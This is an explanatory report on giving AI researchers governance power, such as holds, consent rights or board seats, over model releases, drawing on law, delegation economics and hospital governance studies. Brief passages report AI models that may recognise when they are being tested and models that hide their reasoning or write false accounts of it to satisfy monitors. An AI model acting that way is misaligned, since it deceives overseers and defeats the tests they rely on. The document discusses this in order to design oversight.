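# Technical researchers holding governance power inside the organizations they work for

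## What does it mean for a researcher to hold governance power?

Governance power is a recognised right to take part in an organization's major decisions. People who only do the work those decisions depend on, or give informal advice, do not hold it. Doctors on a hospital's board do, as do employees on the supervisory boards of large German companies. Most technical researchers, the scientists and engineers who build, study or test their employer's technology, do not. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face the practical question of whether their researchers should.

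Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a finished model in nine days, as planned, or delay it. A safety researcher on its staff ran some of the tests. The model passed, but she noticed signs that it could distinguish tests from real use, so she thinks the pass may mean very little. She wants six more weeks to build better tests. The head of product expects a competitor to launch within the month and considers the existing tests good enough.

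The example is invented, but the disagreement is real. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models are safe to release. Some told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back "even when it costs us".

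### Who decides by default

In an ordinary company, the board of directors runs the business or supervises the people who run it. Shareholders elect the directors but don't run the company themselves, and neither do researchers. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Every other US state has an equivalent rule, according to the law textbook on Open Casebook. Shareholders vote on a few large matters, such as mergers, and can usually remove directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who makes most day-to-day decisions, including those about product releases, unless the board has reserved them for itself. The board can also delegate its powers on a subject to a committee of directors, so a safety committee may have the full board's authority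 to stop a release.

Directors owe the company a duty of loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its company law, explains this as putting the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders ahead of any personal motive. Directors also owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and to read critically what management gives them. If they meet both duties and most of them have no conflicting interest, a court will generally not second-guess their decision, even if it turned out badly. Shareholders would therefore be unlikely to win a lawsuit against a board that studied the test results, heard both sides and released the model in good faith, even if the researcher later proved right.

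Delaware's statute protects directors who rely in good faith on an employee's report about matters within that employee's expertise. This gives a researcher a role, but only as a source of information. A board that relied in good faith on a more optimistic report from another team would have the same protection.

### Levels of power, from information to a vote

A researcher's power can fall at several levels between having no say and making the final decision, and lawmakers in other fields have worked out most of these levels in some detail.

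The lowest level of governance power is a right to information. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002), which sets minimum rights for employees across the European Union, defines information as data that the employer passes to employees' representatives so that they can examine a subject. The directive covers jobs, work organisation and the firm's economic situation, so a model release would mostly fall outside it, but the definition is still useful here. The researcher already knows her own results, but a right to information would also let her read other teams' results, the release plan and the summary sent to the chief executive, and check whether that summary mentioned her doubts. She might have to keep all of it to herself, since the directive lets employers bind representatives to confidentiality.

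A consultation right adds the right to be heard before a decision, though others still make the decision. Under the directive, the employer must meet the representatives, respond to their opinion and give reasons for the response. The company in the example would have to hear and answer the argument for taking six more weeks, but could then release the model on schedule. A hearing on the eve of the launch would be almost useless, which is presumably why the directive also requires appropriate timing. Dutch law adds a delay if the works council, which a workplace's employees elect to represent them, disagrees with a plan for, say, a takeover or a major investment. According to *Essentials of the Dutch Works Council Act*, a summary by the legal publisher Sdu, the employer must then wait at least a month, during which the council can go to court.

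A notified override leaves the decision with management but makes it harder to brush the expert aside. Management may reject the advice only if it tells a named outside body, with reasons. The British government has a well-developed version. Each department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior civil servant, who answers personally for how it spends public money. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* lays down what happens when a minister wants something that this officer finds irregular, improper, poor value or unworkable:

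1. The officer looks for a way to change the plan so that it meets the standards.
2. If there is none and the minister insists, the officer asks for a written order, known as a direction.
3. The officer carries out the direction "without further ado".
4. The officer promptly sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and to the state's chief auditor, among others.

It matters that the officer sends the papers, because disclosure then doesn't depend on the minister remembering to do it. Directions have usually been published since 2011, and the government collects them on its *Ministerial Directions* page. If the researcher had a similar power, the chief executive could still release the model in nine days, but only by signing an order to do so over the researcher's written objection, and a regulator would soon have both documents. The order would not make a weak test any better.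 The Treasury similarly says that a direction does not make improper spending proper.

A hold is a power to stop a release or an operation temporarily, until a higher body decides. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires something close to it wherever doctors use radioactive material. Under the NRC's *§ 35.24 Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, management must appoint a Radiation Safety Officer with enough authority and "organizational freedom" to "stop unsafe operations". A researcher with a hold could halt a launch on her own authority, and the board or its safety committee would then have to lift the hold or confirm it. How much power this gives her depends largely on how long the hold lasts. If it lapses after two days unless the board renews it, it is little more than a right to be consulted. If it lasts until the board votes, and the board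 is slow to meet, the company could miss its launch date even when the researcher is wrong.

With a consent right, the decision has no effect until the holder agrees or an arbitrator rules. If the researcher does nothing, the model is not released, whereas with a hold it would be. Under *Annex 16* to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice, for example, a "qualified person" must certify every finished batch of a medicine before the maker can sell it. Dutch works councils also have consent rights over matters such as working hours, pay scales, and health and safety rules, and an employer who cannot get their approval may appeal to a court. In the model release example, the company would have to convince the researcher, run the tests she wants, or persuade an arbitrator that she was being unreasonable.

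The last kind of power is a vote on the final decision, which usually means a seat on the board as an employee director, a board member who also works for the company. This is not obviously more power than a consent right. Boards normally decide by a majority of the directors present, so on a full board of seven the researcher's vote settles the matter only when the other six split evenly. But a director helps decide what the company builds next, how much it spends on testing and who its chief executive is, while someone with a hold or a consent right can only delay or refuse what others propose. A director also has a duty of loyalty, so a researcher on the board has to vote for what she believes is best for the corporation, which may not be what her colleagues on the safety team want.

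### Appointed, elected or designated

How a researcher comes by one of these powers affects what she can do with it, because it settles whom she answers to.

Management can appoint the researcher. This is quick, and managers often know who is good at the job. But she then answers to the people whose decisions she is there to check, and they can replace her with someone more agreeable unless a rule prevents it.

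A researcher's colleagues can elect her, which makes her answerable to the voters, so it matters who can vote. The whole workforce elects a Dutch works council. If an AI company did the same, its sales staff and lawyers would help choose the person who speaks on model safety. If only researchers could vote, the voters would know more about the candidates' competence, but they might also care more about the success of their own projects. Elected members in the Netherlands normally serve three years, during which the employer cannot dismiss them without their written agreement or a magistrate's permission.

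A law or a regulator can also designate a researcher to hold governance power. The British Treasury appoints the head of each government department as that department's principal accounting officer, and Parliament calls that person to account. A researcher in a similar position would work for the company but answer to a public body for her governance duties. That would give her some independence from her managers, though they may treat her as an inspector and tell her less.

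Real posts often mix these. American regulation creates the post of Radiation Safety Officer and lists its powers, but a hospital's management picks the officer. Asking who chooses the holder and who can remove her is probably more useful than asking which label fits.

### Formal and real authority

All of these are kinds of formal authority, the right to decide as written in law, bylaws or company policy. Real authority is actual influence over the outcome, and the two often come apart. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave the standard economic account of why. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold off if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. A boss with no time to study a proposal tends to approve it, for fear of picking something worse. Aghion and Tirole see this at every layer of a company: shareholders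 have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives in turn often rubber-stamp what their divisions send up. Overload and urgency push real authority further down. (Whether the boss would do better to hand over the formal right as well is a separate problem.)

A researcher may already have more influence than the organization chart suggests. A chief executive with nine days left to decide and no background in testing might simply do what she recommends. She can also have formal power but little influence. If she has a consent right but sees only a two-page summary from the product team, she will probably sign whatever she is given.

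Researchers also gain real authority from being hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that power at AI companies rests more with the people who build the models than with the chief executives, because so few people can do the work, though it concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes both the influence and its limits. OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million donation to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised, and in the same week the company fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. This influence lasts only as long as the shortage of talent. It also goes to the people who are hardest to replace, who may not have the best judgement about safety and have no duty to explain how they use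 it.

### The case for researchers, and three objections

The argument for giving researchers formal authority begins with their early knowledge of risks. People who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", wrote Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter published just after OpenAI fired them. They are hardly neutral, but their claim is plausible, because the person running the tests will normally find a problem before the board hears about it.

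A researcher can also tell a sound test from a weak one, and this may matter more. Mills's sources described internal models that hide their reasoning or write out a false account of it to satisfy human monitors. If they are right, a good test score can come from a safe model or from one that has learned what its testers look for, and an executive who sees only the score cannot tell which. The researcher's expertise does not settle how much risk is worth taking for the model's benefits or the company's survival.

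A common objection to giving researchers this power is conflict of interest. A researcher may own shares that will rise if a model's launch goes well, or may have spent two years on the model and want to see it released. A researcher on a safety team may be biased the other way, because the team's budget and standing may grow with the dangers it finds.

Undue pressure is pressure from superiors or schedules that interferes with an expert's independent safety judgement. It can occur without a threat. When a deadline is nine days away and a whole department is waiting, a manager who asks the researcher whether she is really sure makes it harder for her to say that she is.

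Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, exclusion or other harm that an employer imposes on someone for raising a concern or using a safety power. A researcher who expects retaliation may never use her power, so the fear of it puts pressure on her before her employer has done anything.

European data protection law requires many organizations to have a data protection officer. Under *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer*, the employer may not give this officer other duties that create a conflict of interests, instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it.

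Such rules are harder to combine with real power, because the objections to that power call for opposite remedies. The company needs a way to remove a researcher who might serve her own interests, but a researcher whose boss might pressure or punish her needs protection from removal, and that protection also covers researchers with poor judgement. The data protection officer mostly avoids this problem because Article 38 guarantees the officer involvement and a direct line to top management, but no hold or consent right. Letting a researcher stop a release while barring anyone at the company from dismissing her would need a much stronger justification.

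## When is an informed but biased insider the better decision-maker?

Economists have a standard way of weighing an insider's knowledge against her bias. It goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which analyzes how much a decision-maker can learn from a better-informed adviser with somewhat different aims. The model leaves out most of what goes on in a company, but economists can use it to calculate how much bias it takes to outweigh an insider's knowledge.

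### A delay of zero to ten weeks

Suppose the company with the finished model must now decide how long to delay the release, from zero to ten weeks. The right delay depends on how risky the model is. The researcher knows the right delay, but to the board every length in the range is equally likely. Writing the range as 0 to 1 keeps the formulas short, so 0.1 stands for one week. The board wants the right delay, while the researcher wants that delay plus a fixed amount, b, perhaps because her team's standing grows with longer testing. The board knows b. (If she had built the model and wanted it out early, the bias would point the other way and the losses would be the same.) The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so being two weeks off is four times as bad as being one week off.

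If the board decides alone, its best choice is five weeks, the middle of the range. The average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, equivalent to a typical error of 2.9 weeks. If the board hands the decision to the researcher, she is off by b every time, and the loss is b².

The board could also ask for her advice and then decide for itself. Crawford and Sobel showed that she will then reveal only which of several ranges the right delay falls in. The 2005 draft of Harris and Raviv's *A Theory of Board Control and Size* gives the formulas for this case. The number of ranges, N, is at most the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, and the average loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

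| Researcher's bias | Ranges (N) | Board decides alone | Board takes advice | Researcher decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (half a week) | 3 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 (one week) | 2 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 (two weeks) | 2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 (2.7 weeks) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.3 (three weeks) | 1 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

When the researcher's bias is one week, letting her decide leads to about a third of the loss from taking her advice and about an eighth of the loss from ignoring her. When her bias is three weeks, her advice carries no information and her decisions are slightly worse than a guess, so the board should decide alone. Letting her decide and deciding without her are equally good when her bias is about 2.9 weeks, which is the board's typical error without her.

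Taking advice is never the best choice in this table. With two ranges, the expected loss from taking advice is 1/48 + b², which exceeds the b² lost by handing over control, and the multiple of b² grows with more ranges. With one range, the board learns nothing, so advice is no better than deciding alone. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a decision-maker does better to hand control to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. If the right delay could be anything up to twenty weeks, for example, the board could tolerate almost six weeks of bias.

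### Why biased advice becomes vague

Suppose the researcher, with her bias of one week, gives the board an exact figure. If the board took it at face value, she would add a week to the truth. The board knows that, so it would subtract a week, and she would then add two. Whatever discount the board applies, she has a reason to inflate the figure by more, so the board can't rely on an exact figure from her.

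The researcher can still give the board a rough answer. With a bias of one week, the most she can credibly tell it is whether the right delay is under or over three weeks. The board then picks the middle of the range she names, which is either a week and a half or six and a half weeks. If the right delay is two weeks, she would like three. Exaggerating would get her six and a half, which is further from three than a week and a half is, so she tells the truth. She gives the longer answer only when the right delay is more than three weeks. She is honest because the board's two possible choices are so far apart, but that gap also means the board often chooses a delay far from the right one.

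The two ranges are also unequal. "Over three weeks" covers seven of the ten weeks, so the board learns least from a researcher whom everyone expects to ask for more time when a long delay is necessary. Once her bias reaches two and a half weeks, she would give the longer answer whatever the truth, so the board has no reason to listen. Between that point and 2.9 weeks, the board gains nothing by asking her but still benefits from letting her decide.

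### Limits and vetoes

Harris and Raviv note that a board with no information of its own does better to put an upper limit on what the insider can choose than to hand over the whole decision. With a bias of three weeks, the best limit is seven weeks. The researcher still overshoots when the right delay is short, but she can no longer ask for ten weeks when seven or eight would do. The average loss falls from 0.090 under full delegation to 0.054, well below the 0.083 when the board decides alone. With the limit set correctly, some delegation beats none for any bias under five weeks. A hold that lapses after a fixed time is a limit of this kind, so the "decide alone" row of the table is weaker evidence against giving biased researchers power than it first appears.

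Dessein found that keeping a veto over the expert as a safeguard typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A plausible reason is that a veto recreates the problem with advice: the expert proposes what she thinks will be approved, so her proposals reflect less of what she knows.

*Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) showed that the choice between delegating to a biased expert and keeping a veto depends on what she would do without the veto. If the threat of a veto stops her from proposing bad projects she would otherwise carry out, and such projects are likely enough, the veto beats delegation at any feasible level of bias. Harris and Raviv describe a consistent experiment by Gillette and colleagues (2003). Insiders knew what each project was worth and preferred to accept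 all of them, while outsiders did not know but held a veto. In the vast majority of cases, the good projects went ahead and the bad ones did not. But the average project in that experiment lost money. Harris and Raviv suspect that if most projects had been good, participants would have accepted all of them and the outsiders' control would have made no difference.

The discussion so far concerns a board's veto over an expert, but a researcher's consent right is a veto over what management proposes. *When Should Control Be Shared?* models vetoes for a company's stakeholders where only management can make proposals. When management's interests clearly coincide with the efficient outcome, the best arrangement in the model gives stakeholders no veto, because requiring their votes can cause deadlock. The model applies only loosely to safety researchers, since its stakeholders know less than management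 and a safety researcher may know more. Still, it suggests limiting consent rights to decisions where management has a reason to choose badly, such as setting a release date when a competitor is close behind.

### Who investigates and who keeps quiet

So far the researcher has known the right answer without having to work for it. In practice somebody has to design and run the tests, and how hard they try depends partly on whether the results will be used. This is the main argument for delegation in Aghion and Tirole, whose distinction between formal and real authority came up earlier. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss has the last word and learns enough to choose for herself, the subordinate's investigation is wasted.

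To take invented numbers, suppose the boss has a 60% chance of becoming informed, and the boss's favourite project is worth half as much to the researcher as her own favourite. If the boss has formal authority, becoming informed is worth 40% of the full benefit to the researcher, because her information matters only when the boss stays uninformed. If the researcher has formal authority, becoming informed is worth 70%, because she gets the full benefit instead of the 30% she could expect by leaving the choice to the boss. She will therefore investigate more when she has authority, but the boss will lose control and investigate less.

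Deimen and Szalay (2017) show that asking an expert for advice can be better than delegating the decision to her when she chooses what to investigate. If she has the power to decide, she finds out what she herself would most like to do. If she has to persuade someone else, she may find it worthwhile to study questions that matter to both of them, and advice is better when she does. Similarly, safety researchers who could stop a launch without convincing anyone might spend their time on the risks they find most interesting, while having to explain themselves to the board would push them toward the risks that bear on its decision.

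Authority also affects what information people share. Aghion and Tirole found that when a subordinate's aims are far from her boss's, she withholds information that would help the boss investigate, because a well-informed boss is more likely to overrule her. A subordinate who holds formal authority doesn't face this risk. When the two have similar aims, the difference disappears, and it can reverse if communicating takes some effort.

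Chief executives face a similar choice about how much to tell their boards. In Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), a chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also closer supervision. Because an independent board supervises more strictly, the chief executive may tell it less, so a board friendlier to management can be the better choice.

An employee director from the safety team would presumably make the board stricter, since she knows which questions to ask. Executives might respond by having their frank conversations before the board meets. But it is harder to withhold information from her than from the directors in the model, because her colleagues can tell her what the tests found. Harris and Raviv report that Adams and Ferreira also used an early version of their model to consider splitting the work between a monitoring board and an advisory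 board, as many European companies do. A researchers' council could similarly advise management without judging it, though it would then do little to restrain a chief executive set on a launch.

### When insiders should control the board

In Harris and Raviv's model, insiders learn about the company by working in it. Outside directors can learn about other things that bear on the decision, but only if they make the effort. Insiders also want the company to be larger than is best for its owners, and because of that conflict neither side tells the other everything it knows. The published version of the paper, Harris and Raviv (2008), concludes that shareholders can sometimes be better off with a board that insiders control.

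According to the draft, insider control is better if the insiders' information matters so much that sensible outsiders would always defer to it. This requires the insiders' information to be more than six times as important as what the outsiders could find out, where importance is measured by the spread of outcomes that the information accounts for. If the two kinds of information matter about equally, outsiders should be in control. A large insider bias also usually favors outsider control.

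Harris and Raviv found that outsiders with control delegate too rarely, so it matters who has control even though outsiders can always delegate. Outsiders with some information of their own keep decisions they would do better to hand over, and in some cases the company would be better off if they had learned nothing.

A ratio of six to one is hard to reach for a release decision as a whole. Researchers know the most about how the AI system behaves, but they usually know less than the directors about the company's finances and legal exposure, and perhaps no more than anyone else about how much risk the public will accept. Six to one looks easy to reach on a narrow question, such as whether a particular test was sound. The model therefore gives considerable support to letting researchers settle technical questions within a decision that somebody else makes, but little to letting them control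 the board.

### What changes when the decision is about safety

These models describe investments and company size, and several of their assumptions fail for a dangerous technology. One is that the decision-maker can choose any point on a scale, whereas a board often has to answer yes or no. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies a yes-or-no decision with an expert who leans toward yes. If the expert's bias is small, the decision-maker follows the recommendation, so advice and delegation lead to the same decision. If the bias is large, she may do better to ignore the expert, which she can do only if she hasn't delegated the decision. Dessein's preference for delegation over advice therefore does not carry over to a choice between releasing an AI model and withholding it.

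Garfagnini and colleagues also considered a decision-maker with some information of her own. In that case, taking the expert's advice works better than requiring both parties to agree before the project goes ahead. When both must agree, the expert's approval matters only if the other party also approves, so the expert can be less careful about giving it. A consent right for researchers could have the same weakness if each side relied on the other to do the checking.

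In the model, the board also knows the size of the researcher's bias. Nobody can put such a figure on a real researcher, and uncertainty about it raises the expected loss because the loss grows with the square of the bias. Suppose she is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of four weeks, for an average of two weeks. A known bias of two weeks would produce a loss of 0.040, but letting her decide produces an average loss of 0.080, almost as bad as doing without her. Garfagnini and colleagues cite work by Ottaviani (2000) in which uncertainty about the expert's bias makes advice better than delegation.

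*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to the expert. Its decision-maker does not know how likely the various outcomes are and tries to make the worst case as mild as possible. If she must pick one fixed rule, she should delegate fully when the expert's bias is at most 0.5, or five weeks in the example, and not at all when it is larger. This is because an informed expert is off by at most her own bias, while a board that always picks the middle could be off by five weeks.

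Rules that include some randomness do even better. The best one always allows a default choice, forbids anything slightly above it, and permits larger departures within limits that vary at random. The same rule is still the best when the decision-maker knows only the largest bias the expert might have. A company is unlikely to set a safety officer's powers at random, but it could rule out small interventions. A researcher who can halt a launch only for a month or more, not for a few days, won't do it over a minor doubt.

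The result depends heavily on the expert being right about the facts, and the researcher in the example is worried that the model may recognise its tests. If the uncertainty left after her testing causes a loss of 0.05, the total loss from her decisions is 0.05 plus b², and the bias that the board can tolerate falls from 2.9 weeks to 1.8. If she learns nothing from the tests, it falls to zero. If models became better at recognising tests, the case for giving researchers the decision would therefore be weaker, even though the board's position would also be worse.

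Researchers with the same aims may also disagree with each other. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a person should delegate every possible decision to someone who shares her aims only if she trusts him totally. This means that if she learns he expects some quantity to be at least a given level, she comes to expect the same. A board can't trust two researchers this way if they contradict each other. Delegating only in particular contexts requires less trust, which again favours a narrow grant of power.

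Squared costs also treat delays that are too long and too short as equally bad. That is plainly wrong for a model that could do catastrophic harm, because the company can end a delay at any time but may be unable to undo a release. Suppose a harmful release would do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. Releasing then makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 1%. However biased or mistaken a researcher is, wrongly stopping the release loses at most the benefit of a safe one, while wrongly approving it could do 99 times as much damage.

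For this reason, a right to stop requires much less trust in its holder than a right to proceed, even if nobody knows her bias and her tests are poor. The argument is stronger still for a hold, because the board can lift it. Aghion and Tirole describe a middle course in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in afterwards, at a cost. That arrangement suits a hold well but would be reckless for a release, because the boss might step in too late. The argument assumes that waiting is fairly safe. If the new model would repair a dangerous flaw in one already in use, or if a less careful competitor would fill the gap, a wrong stop could do far more harm than the loss of the launch.

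The number of people who can stop a release matters too. If ten researchers could each stop a release alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe model to be dangerous, at least one of them would stop it about 40% of the time. The most alarmed researcher would in effect set the company's policy. Requiring two of the ten to agree would cut the figure to about 9%, but it would sometimes mean overruling the one researcher who had noticed a real problem.

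## Do hospitals do better when doctors help to govern them?

Doctors helped govern hospitals long before AI companies existed, so hospitals provide a real-world check on some of these arguments. A doctor can sit on a hospital's board or run the hospital as its chief executive. In the United States, doctors also govern as a group through the medical staff, the body of doctors permitted to treat patients at the hospital. It vets its own members and reports to the board. Nearly all the statistical research concerns boards and chief executives, although the medical staff is the closer model for a council of researchers.

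### How an American medical staff governs itself

Traditionally, many of these doctors did not work for the hospital. The California HealthCare Foundation's *A Tighter Bond* (2009) describes the usual bargain, in which independent doctors could admit their patients and in return helped to improve the quality of care and covered emergencies. Such a hospital needs its doctors to bring in patients, and it can't threaten their salaries because it doesn't pay them. The bargain has weakened as hospitals have hired more doctors directly.

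The law supports self-government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 487* (2017) summarizes state rules that expect any hospital with five or more doctors on its medical staff to provide for the staff's organization, membership and self-governance. Federal rules apply to hospitals that take patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. They make the medical staff responsible for the quality of care and accountable to the board. The process usually runs like this:

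1. A doctor applies for privileges, which are permission to carry out particular kinds of treatment at the hospital.
2. Doctors on a credentials committee check the applicant's licence, training and record.
3. The medical executive committee, most of whose members must be doctors, recommends whether to accept the applicant.
4. The board decides. It has to consider the recommendation but can reject it.
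5. Colleagues review the doctor's work from then on, and the doctor has to reapply every two or three years.
6. If complaints or bad results pile up, a committee of doctors investigates and may recommend restricting or ending the doctor's privileges. When patients are in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend the doctor first and hold the hearing afterwards.
7. The doctor can ask for a hearing before people who are not economic competitors. The board has the last word, and the hospital must report any restriction of more than 30 days to a national database that other hospitals consult.

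Most of this is formally a consultation right, but few lay directors can judge a surgeon's technique, so the doctors' recommendation usually carries a lot of real authority. The emergency suspension works as a hold. The medical staff also has a consent right over changes to its bylaws, because the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals, does not let either the board or the staff change them alone.

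In 2012 federal regulators also required every hospital board to include a member of the medical staff. Some public hospitals could not easily comply because voters elect their boards or officials appoint them. In 2014 the regulators dropped the requirement and instead made boards consult the medical staff's leader directly.

The medical staff has power mainly over its own members and much less say in what the hospital builds or charges. If an AI company copied the arrangement, the researcher who wanted six more weeks of testing could help decide who was competent to test models and whether they had tested them properly, but management would still choose the release date.

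### What the comparisons found

In 2009, doctors ran only 235 of the 6,500 hospitals in the United States, but they were far more common at the highest-ranked ones. *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011) examined who ran the 100 hospitals that the magazine *US News & World Report* scored highest in each of three fields: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Doctors ran between 34 and 51 of the 100 hospitals in each field. Their hospitals scored 8 to 9 points out of 100 higher than the others, a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

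Part of the magazine's score comes from a survey asking doctors which hospitals they rate highly. A hospital that is famous among doctors will do well in the survey and can probably also attract a famous doctor to run it. Tasi, Keswani and Bozic (2017), in *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?*, found that doctor-led systems among the 115 largest US hospitals had higher ratings, but found no difference in revenue or profit margins. They used the same magazine's ratings, so reputation may explain the higher ratings in their study too.

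Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas (2013), in *Clinicians on the board*, collected 240 yearly observations of English hospital trusts, the semi-autonomous bodies that run public hospitals, between 2006 and 2009. Every trust's board must include a medical director, so they were largely comparing boards that had only this one doctor with boards that had a second. The predicted chance of getting the regulator's top quality rating was 23% for a board with one doctor among twelve directors and 30% for a board with two among eleven. Nurses on the board made no clear difference, and neither did having a doctor as chief executive, though only about one trust in ten had a doctor in that job.

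The ratings relied heavily on hospitals' own reports, so Veronesi and colleagues also used a standardised mortality ratio, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients. The result pointed the same way. In their fullest model, a second doctor on the board was associated with about six fewer deaths for every hundred expected. One extra vote at a monthly meeting is unlikely to save that many lives, so the figure probably reflects something else about the hospitals that have two doctors on the board.

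Most other studies also link medical leadership to better performance. Bai and Krishnan (2015) compared California hospitals with and without doctors on the board. A review of this research, *Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?*, lists their study among those that found better care under medical leadership. It also lists one study that found no difference and another, by Kaiser and colleagues, in which medically led institutions had lower mortality and higher patient satisfaction but worse finances. Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, reviewed the quantitative research on acute hospitals and found generally positive results, with a handful of negative ones for financial and social performance. Both reviews are limited by the designs of the studies they cover, many of which looked at only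 a single period.

Only one of these findings directly concerns formal authority. *Medicine and management in European hospitals* summarizes work by Rotar, Botje and colleagues in seven countries. Hospitals had implemented quality management systems more fully where doctors in management had formal responsibility for decisions. These systems are meant to improve care, but the finding does not show that patients did better.

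### Good hospitals may simply choose doctors

Doctor-led hospitals could score higher because better hospitals attract doctors who want to lead. In an invented example, 100 excellent hospitals score 40 each, 100 ordinary ones score 20 each, and who runs them has no effect on the scores. These doctors prefer prestigious hospitals, so they end up running 60 of the excellent ones and 20 of the ordinary ones. The doctor-led hospitals then average 35 points and the rest about 27, a gap of roughly the size Goodall found.

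Goodall raises this possibility herself. She adds that the best hospitals have the widest choice of candidates, so their choice of doctors is still interesting. That is fair, but they may choose doctors only because they tend to be university hospitals, where custom favours a professor of medicine.

Veronesi and colleagues tried to rule out selection. They used one year's board to explain the next year's rating, which helps little if good hospitals tend to stay good. They also used instrumental variables, which must affect the number of doctors on the board but have no other connection with quality. One of their two instruments was the chief executive's background, which could plausibly affect quality in other ways.

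Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Role of Top Managers in the Public Sector*, found direct evidence of this kind of sorting among hospital directors in general. They followed English directors as they changed jobs. Those who had done well at one hospital were, if anything, more likely to move to a prestigious or better-performing one.

### Chile changes how it picks hospital chiefs

The best way around this problem is to study cases where something outside the hospital changes who runs it. Until the mid-2000s, a strong social norm in Chile reserved the top job in public hospitals for doctors, who held 99% of these posts in 2004. A law passed after a corruption scandal replaced discretionary appointments with open competitions. A recruitment firm graded the applicants, a committee picked three finalists, and the official in charge chose among them. Pay for the job also rose by about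 25%. Hospitals adopted the system at different times from 2005 onwards, so Muñoz and Otero could compare each adopter with hospitals that had not yet switched (*Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, 2025).

The share of patients who died in hospital, which had averaged 2.6%, fell by about 8% over the following three years. Muñoz and Otero found no sign that hospitals had achieved this by turning away sicker people. By 2019 only 53% of chief executives in the hospitals that had adopted the system were doctors.

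It is tempting to conclude that hospitals improved because doctors lost control of them. But the doctors who lost out were those without management training. Doctors who had studied management actually became more common at the top, and their hospitals did as well as anyone's:

| Chief executive after the reform | Approximate change in death rate |
|---|---|
| Doctor with management training | 9% lower |
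| Non-doctor with management training | 8% lower |
| No management training | 3% lower (not distinguishable from zero) |

So a medical degree neither helped nor hurt a chief executive who knew how to manage. Muñoz and Otero point out that management training may not be the only cause of the better results, because better managers may be more likely to seek it. Higher pay alone doesn't seem to explain the results either, because when Chile later raised pay only for chief executives who were doctors, their performance did not noticeably change.

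Evidence from England is hard to reconcile with this. Janke and colleagues used the moves of about 1,500 directors between 2000 and 2014 to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the hospital. Lasting differences between hospitals explained 22% to 74% of the variation in measures such as waiting times, surpluses and infections, while differences between directors explained 1% to 9%. A chief executive who did well at one hospital was no more likely than others to do well at the next.

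We can learn little about doctors from this result. In the earlier version of the study, *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (2019), only 33 of 469 chief executives were doctors, and the later version leaves out medical directors because the pay records cover only part of their earnings. The result does make it harder to believe that a chief executive's background could transform a large hospital in the 3.7 years that an English director typically stays. Hospital size may partly explain the contrast with Chile. The average English hospital treats more than 75,000 patients a year, about twelve times as many as the average Chilean one in Muñoz and Otero's data.

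A newer American study, *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care* (Glenn, 2026), examined what happened after Medicare began to penalise hospitals whose patients were readmitted too often soon after going home. Among nonprofit hospitals, those with no doctors in the executive team cut readmissions faster than those that always had at least one. The hospitals without doctors responded to the financial incentive much as for-profit hospitals did.

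This result may not count against the doctors, because hospitals cut readmissions partly by being selective about patients. Glenn cites an earlier estimate that this selection accounted for around 40% of the national fall. Executives who care more about patients than about the penalty would be slower to select in this way, and Glenn finds that this priority explains part of the gap. Doctors' expertise seems to explain some of it too. The comparison includes only 62 hospitals that always had a doctor on the management team, and they were on average twice as large as the 389 that never did. Still, it is the best evidence here that experts in management can weaken the effect of a financial incentive, which is much of what people hope safety researchers would do at an AI company. The difference disappeared when Glenn looked only at whether the chief executive was a doctor, so the rest of the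 team evidently matters.

### When doctors' own interests are at stake

Doctors can also use their position to benefit themselves. The clearest evidence comes from self-referral, in which a doctor sends patients for a service that earns the doctor money. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office found that doctors who had started to profit from scans they ordered increased their MRI and CT referrals by about 67% in two years, while other doctors' referrals stayed fairly flat. Sicker patients are unlikely to explain the increase, because the same doctors were compared before and after.

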